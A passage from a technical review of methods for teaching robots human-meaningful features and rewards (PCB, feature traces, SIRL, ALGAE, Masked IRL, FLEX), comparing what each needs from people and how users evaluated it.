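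Paxton and colleagues found the relation "aligned" difficult to learn because the ShapeNet objects they trained on were not well aligned. The 10 minutes needed for 500 labels therefore doesn't include the work of aligning the object models, which is part of the human effort that makes those labels sufficient. This work isn't repeated for every user, since the same models can serve many people and concepts. The robot also doesn't need aligned models when it acts, because φ_h works from the point cloud. But when a new kind of object is added to the training scenes, someone has to decide which way it faces.

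That decision may not match the user's. For example, the models of hammers and pans might both have an x-axis pointing away from the handle, while a user thinks of the handle side as the front of a pan. φ_l receives the objects' poses and perhaps their boxes, but not their types. If the user has said that size doesn't matter, φ_l doesn't receive the boxes either, so it can't treat pans differently from hammers.

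### One concept at a time

In all these tests, the robot maximizes a single concept. Placing the mug upright near a can requires two concepts, each with its own weight. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues did not learn such weights or test a reward function that combines several concepts. Bobu mentions "chaining" concepts as a possible extension, as in "mug upright and in front of the hammer". The evidence that learned features help robots learn reward functions comes from other methods.

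Combining concepts would probably make errors more frequent. If an optimizer satisfied each of two concepts 70% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would satisfy both 49% of the time. The scores may also not be comparable, because each network learns from its own set of yes-or-no answers. A score of 0.9 for "near" may not be as good to the user as 0.9 for "upright". A robot that has to balance one concept against the other would need more information from the user, such as which of two arrangements they prefer.

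## Other ways to give a robot human-meaningful features

Feature traces, like PCB, teach a robot one feature at a time. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) defines a trace as a sequence of states along which the feature's value only falls. To teach a robot arm to keep a mug away from a laptop, a person holds the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is at its highest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The paper also includes experiments on reward learning, which PCB lacks.

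One trace yields a lot of training data because every earlier state should score at least as high as every later one. The traces averaged 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. For each pair, with s earlier than s′, training raises the probability

P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A second term in the loss pushes the feature toward the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The learned feature is therefore graded, so the robot can use it to tell that 5 centimeters from the laptop is closer than 15. PCB's yes-or-no answers may not provide that information.

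The network took a much simpler input than a point cloud, 27 coordinates for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects. The team assumed that the robot knew where the objects were. Training on positions and orientations together worked poorly because the two were correlated, so the team used one or the other for each feature. PCB's feature queries also narrow the input, but the user decides what to remove.

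### From taught features to rewards

In their first reward experiment, Bobu and colleagues gave the arm two features and left out a third that mattered. When a person pushes the arm, the robot computes the most efficient push that would have changed its known features the same way. If the person's push was much less efficient, the person was probably correcting something the robot has no feature for, so the robot asks for traces. It then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

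The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations and also received the two known features as input. The arm with the taught feature came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. It was still closer when novices provided the traces, even though an expert had recorded the baseline's demonstrations on a physical arm.

The 12 novices dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. Each gave 10 traces for each of three features, and the errors of the resulting features were far closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the team told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature themselves.

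The second experiment started with no features. The arm learned one, two or three features from traces, then learned their weights from one to three demonstrations. Features taught by an expert again gave better rewards overall than learning from demonstrations alone, but features taught by the novices gave no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues point out that dragging an arm through a 3D scene with a mouse is awkward and that the competing method had expert data. A single noisy feature was still useful alongside two good ones. A reward made only of noisy features was not useful, and a PCB user who teaches several concepts would be building that kind of reward.

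### Teaching without naming the features

PCB and feature traces both need a person who can say which feature they are teaching. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this requirement in *SIRL*, where the robot shows a person three movements and the person picks the two most alike. Someone who cares about laptops and tables will pair two movements that stay close to the table and far from the laptop, even if the paths look different.

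A network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, six in the simulated experiments. Training brings the lists for the chosen pair together and pushes the third away, using the loss

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here A and P are the chosen pair, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between two lists. The loss is zero when d(A, N) exceeds d(A, P) by at least the margin α.

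With a simulated arm and a simulated human, 100 of these queries were too few on their own to teach the network anything useful. A network trained on 1,000 supported better reward learning than any of the alternatives, including networks trained on the same number of questions about which movement a person preferred.

Ten people then each answered 100 queries about two features, and the team pooled their answers. The resulting network predicted the true features twice as well as an untrained one. It also worked about as well for a person whose answers were left out of the pool as for the contributors, so people can share the work of teaching. But reward learning improved much less than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently when they rotated the view, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other.

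The six numbers also have no names, so if the robot keeps coming too close to the laptop, the user can't tell which number is wrong or reteach it separately, as they could with a PCB concept.

### A definition of alignment between representations

In 2024, Bobu and colleagues proposed a formula for how well a robot's features match a person's. Let φ_H be the list of things the person pays attention to and φ_R the robot's list. Their alignment is

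ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The first term, the recovery error, measures how closely weighted sums of the robot's numbers can reproduce the person's numbers across all states or sequences of states. The matrix F holds the weights. The second term penalizes the length of the robot's list, and the designer sets the size of this penalty with λ.

Suppose a person cares about "near" and "upright". A robot with exactly those two features has no recovery error and a penalty of 2λ. A robot with only "near" has a penalty of λ but can't reproduce "upright". A robot that uses a raw cloud of 1,000 points has a penalty of 3,000λ. The cloud may show that a mug is upright, but no weighted sum of its coordinates can identify this for every mug.

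Bobu and colleagues sort learned representations into raw observations, feature sets, embeddings (lists of numbers, as in SIRL), and graphs. They place PCB among the feature sets, next to feature traces, as a way to reduce the human effort of teaching each feature. They rate feature sets as highly interpretable but note that a set may lack something the person cares about.

They also report that a taught feature set had a third of the alignment error of raw input, and that the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. Both results restate evidence from the feature-trace experiments in terms of alignment, so neither is an independent test. No one has measured how well PCB's concepts align with those of real users.

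The formula counts every state equally, which is a weakness when robots optimize. A detector that doesn't distinguish standing mugs from upside-down ones could have a fairly low recovery error and still mislead an optimizer.

### When the robot has to set up its own questions

PCB can ask about any scene because a simulator can put objects anywhere. A robot learning from physical objects has to arrange each scene before asking about it. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) studies this problem for predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about particular objects, such as "this block covers that target". A planner uses predicates to describe goals and the effects of actions.

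In one of their environments, blocks always start away from the targets. To find out whether a half-covered target counts as covered, the robot has to pick up a block and put it down partly over the target. To choose such actions, it simulates many possible action sequences and takes the one with the highest total uncertainty across its states. Along the way, it asks about every statement whose entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is above 0.05, which means any statement it is less than roughly 99% sure about.

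Across three simulated environments, this robot solved as many new tasks as one that asked about everything, and it asked far fewer questions. It also concentrated its questions on the hard cases. In the block-covering environment, 84% of them were about "covers" and 6% were about whether the hand was empty.

The uncertainty came from a group of networks that started from different random weights, and replacing the group with a single network worsened performance. PCB's confusion rule relies on a single network, so using a group might improve it. The experiments otherwise resemble PCB's first stage, in that a script gave the answers and the robot knew the exact state of every object.

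### Features from language models

In 2024, several teams began getting features from language models, which already contain a lot of common sense about what matters to people. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, ALGAE. A language model compares a user's demonstration with the robot's best current attempt, names a feature that explains the difference, and writes code to compute it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible movement, a simulated arm using ALGAE scored 0.93 at avoiding a laptop in a new location, compared with 0.38 when it used a reward learned from the raw state. The team ran no user study, and the program checked the true features to determine when to stop, which a robot in a home couldn't do because it wouldn't have them.

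Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to decide which inputs matter. Their robot hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe the state, including the positions of the person, laptop and table. Given "Stay away from the laptop", the model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant (m = 1) and everything else as irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds a penalty

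Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

where r is the learned reward and s^(j) is the state with its j-th number randomly changed. The penalty teaches the network that moving the table shouldn't affect the reward.

The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-conditioned reward learning and used up to 4.7 times less data. Most of the tests used simulated preferences. For the real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations. There, the shortfall between the movements chosen using the learned rewards and the best available movements was 45% smaller than with the older method.

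The team also tried deleting the inputs that the language model had marked as irrelevant, as PCB does after a feature query. Deletion did poorly because the model sometimes marked the wrong inputs. With the penalty, the demonstrations can override such mistakes. PCB could use the same penalty instead of deletion, so that a wrong answer about object size would no longer remove the sizes from every scene.

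Vague instructions made the masks worse. Of the inputs marked as relevant, 79% were actually relevant when the instruction was clear, but only 53% were when it was vague, such as "Stay away". For vague instructions, this rose to 71% when a language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding.

A feature can also matter more in some situations than others. For example, a mug's tilt matters when the mug is full but not when it is empty. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) handles this with a second function, φ′(φ(s), s), which takes a feature's value and the state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The reward's weights then apply to the adjusted values, so a person's general priorities can stay the same while the context changes. With 5 to 10 queries, the method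 did up to 15% better than the alternatives, and 12 people tried it in person. It assumes that the robot already has the original feature, which could be a PCB concept, since a concept's output also runs from 0 to 1.

### Editing features by talking to the robot

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which lets a user revise the whole feature set in ordinary language. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, generalize that feature to all electronics, and remove a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. The robot learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

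In seven grid-world scenarios that needed different combinations of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behavior. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The team assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study doesn't show how well FLEX learns participants' own preferences.

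FLEX's features are short programs that look up objects' true positions and labels such as "electronic". They don't have to recognize a laptop or find its center in a partial view, which PCB's second stage is designed to do.

Features written as code may also fix a distance the user never chose. The prompt that requests the code includes an example feature for the arm with a margin of 0.4 meters. A feature written the same way treats a mug 0.45 meters from the laptop like one across the room, and no weight learned from demonstrations can change that. FLEX also ignores the degree in a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop". The team acknowledges this and adds that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

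Two other projects address how a robot discovers that it needs a feature. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, a user steps in when the robot makes a mistake, and the robot learns a feature that explains the failure. In an experiment on household tasks with 48 participants, adding features this way improved performance and the participants' ratings of workload and usability. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu start from demonstrations and detect which features those demonstrations give too little information about.

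| Method | What the person supplies | What the features run on | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | Hundreds of labels or arranged scenes per concept | Point clouds | None on accuracy |
| Feature traces | About 10 traces per feature | Known positions or orientations | 12 people, simulated arm |
| SIRL | Hundreds of similarity judgments, which people can share | Known positions and orientations | 10 people, simulated arm |
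| Li and Silver | Yes-or-no answers and demonstrations | Full object states | None |
| ALGAE | A few demonstrations | Code that reads object positions | None |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | 19 known state variables | Two experts, real arm |
| Calibrated features | Answers to a few queries | Existing features and the state | 12 people, in person |
| FLEX | Typed corrections and demonstrations | Code that reads positions and labels | 12 people, simulated arm |

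PCB is the only method in the table that computes its features directly from depth-camera data. The others need a separate vision system to find the objects. Peng and colleagues built one that located objects for a Spot robot by segmenting and captioning its camera images. PCB also needs segmentation, but it doesn't need the objects' poses. Its evidence from users is among the weakest of the methods in the table.

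### General reward models and personal concepts

Large vision-language reward models need neither the human teaching nor the object positions that PCB needs. Robometer, the model that Luo and colleagues tested, can judge whether a robot has opened a drawer, which none of PCB's nine concepts covers. It also needs no new human answers for each user. Training on Robometer's scores produced a measured improvement on a physical robot, while PCB's team reported no success rate for its physical robot.

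The same training nearly tripled the arm's wrong-drawer failures. A spatial concept trained on labeled examples of the middle and upper drawers might have told them apart. But PCB's detectors also make many mistakes when a robot optimizes them. Without a test of both approaches on the same task, the drawer result doesn't show that PCB would do better, though it is a reason to check a general model carefully.

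A personal concept has a clearer advantage when users mean different things by the same word. An instruction to put the mug "near" the can doesn't contain the user's preferred distance, however good a model is at processing English. PCB can learn that distance from examples, and the designer can check it by moving a simulated mug away from the can and noting where φ_l's output drops below 0.5. If the distance is wrong, the user can correct "near" by answering more queries, without affecting "upright". φ_h is harder to inspect because its input is a point cloud, but the designer can run the same test on it.

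Language models weaken even this argument. A user who can say "within 10 centimeters" can get a program that applies exactly that limit, and a program is easier to read than a neural network. A user who can't name a number may not need PCB either. If a language model supplies a rule with one unknown distance between 0 and 50 centimeters, six consistent yes-or-no answers, each halving the range, can find it to within a centimeter. PCB needs hundreds of answers because it doesn't assume a particular rule. The extra answers are worthwhile only for concepts that people recognize but can't easily describe, and these studies don't show how common such concepts are.

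PCB's second stage could be useful without its first. FLEX writes programs that compute features from true object positions, which a simulator can supply. Such a program could label the 80,000 scenes in place of φ_l, and φ_h could learn the feature from their point clouds. The robot could then compute the feature from its depth camera data, and the user would have answered six questions or none. Any mistake in the program, such as a 40-centimeter margin the user did not request, would pass into φ_h, just as φ_l's mistakes do.
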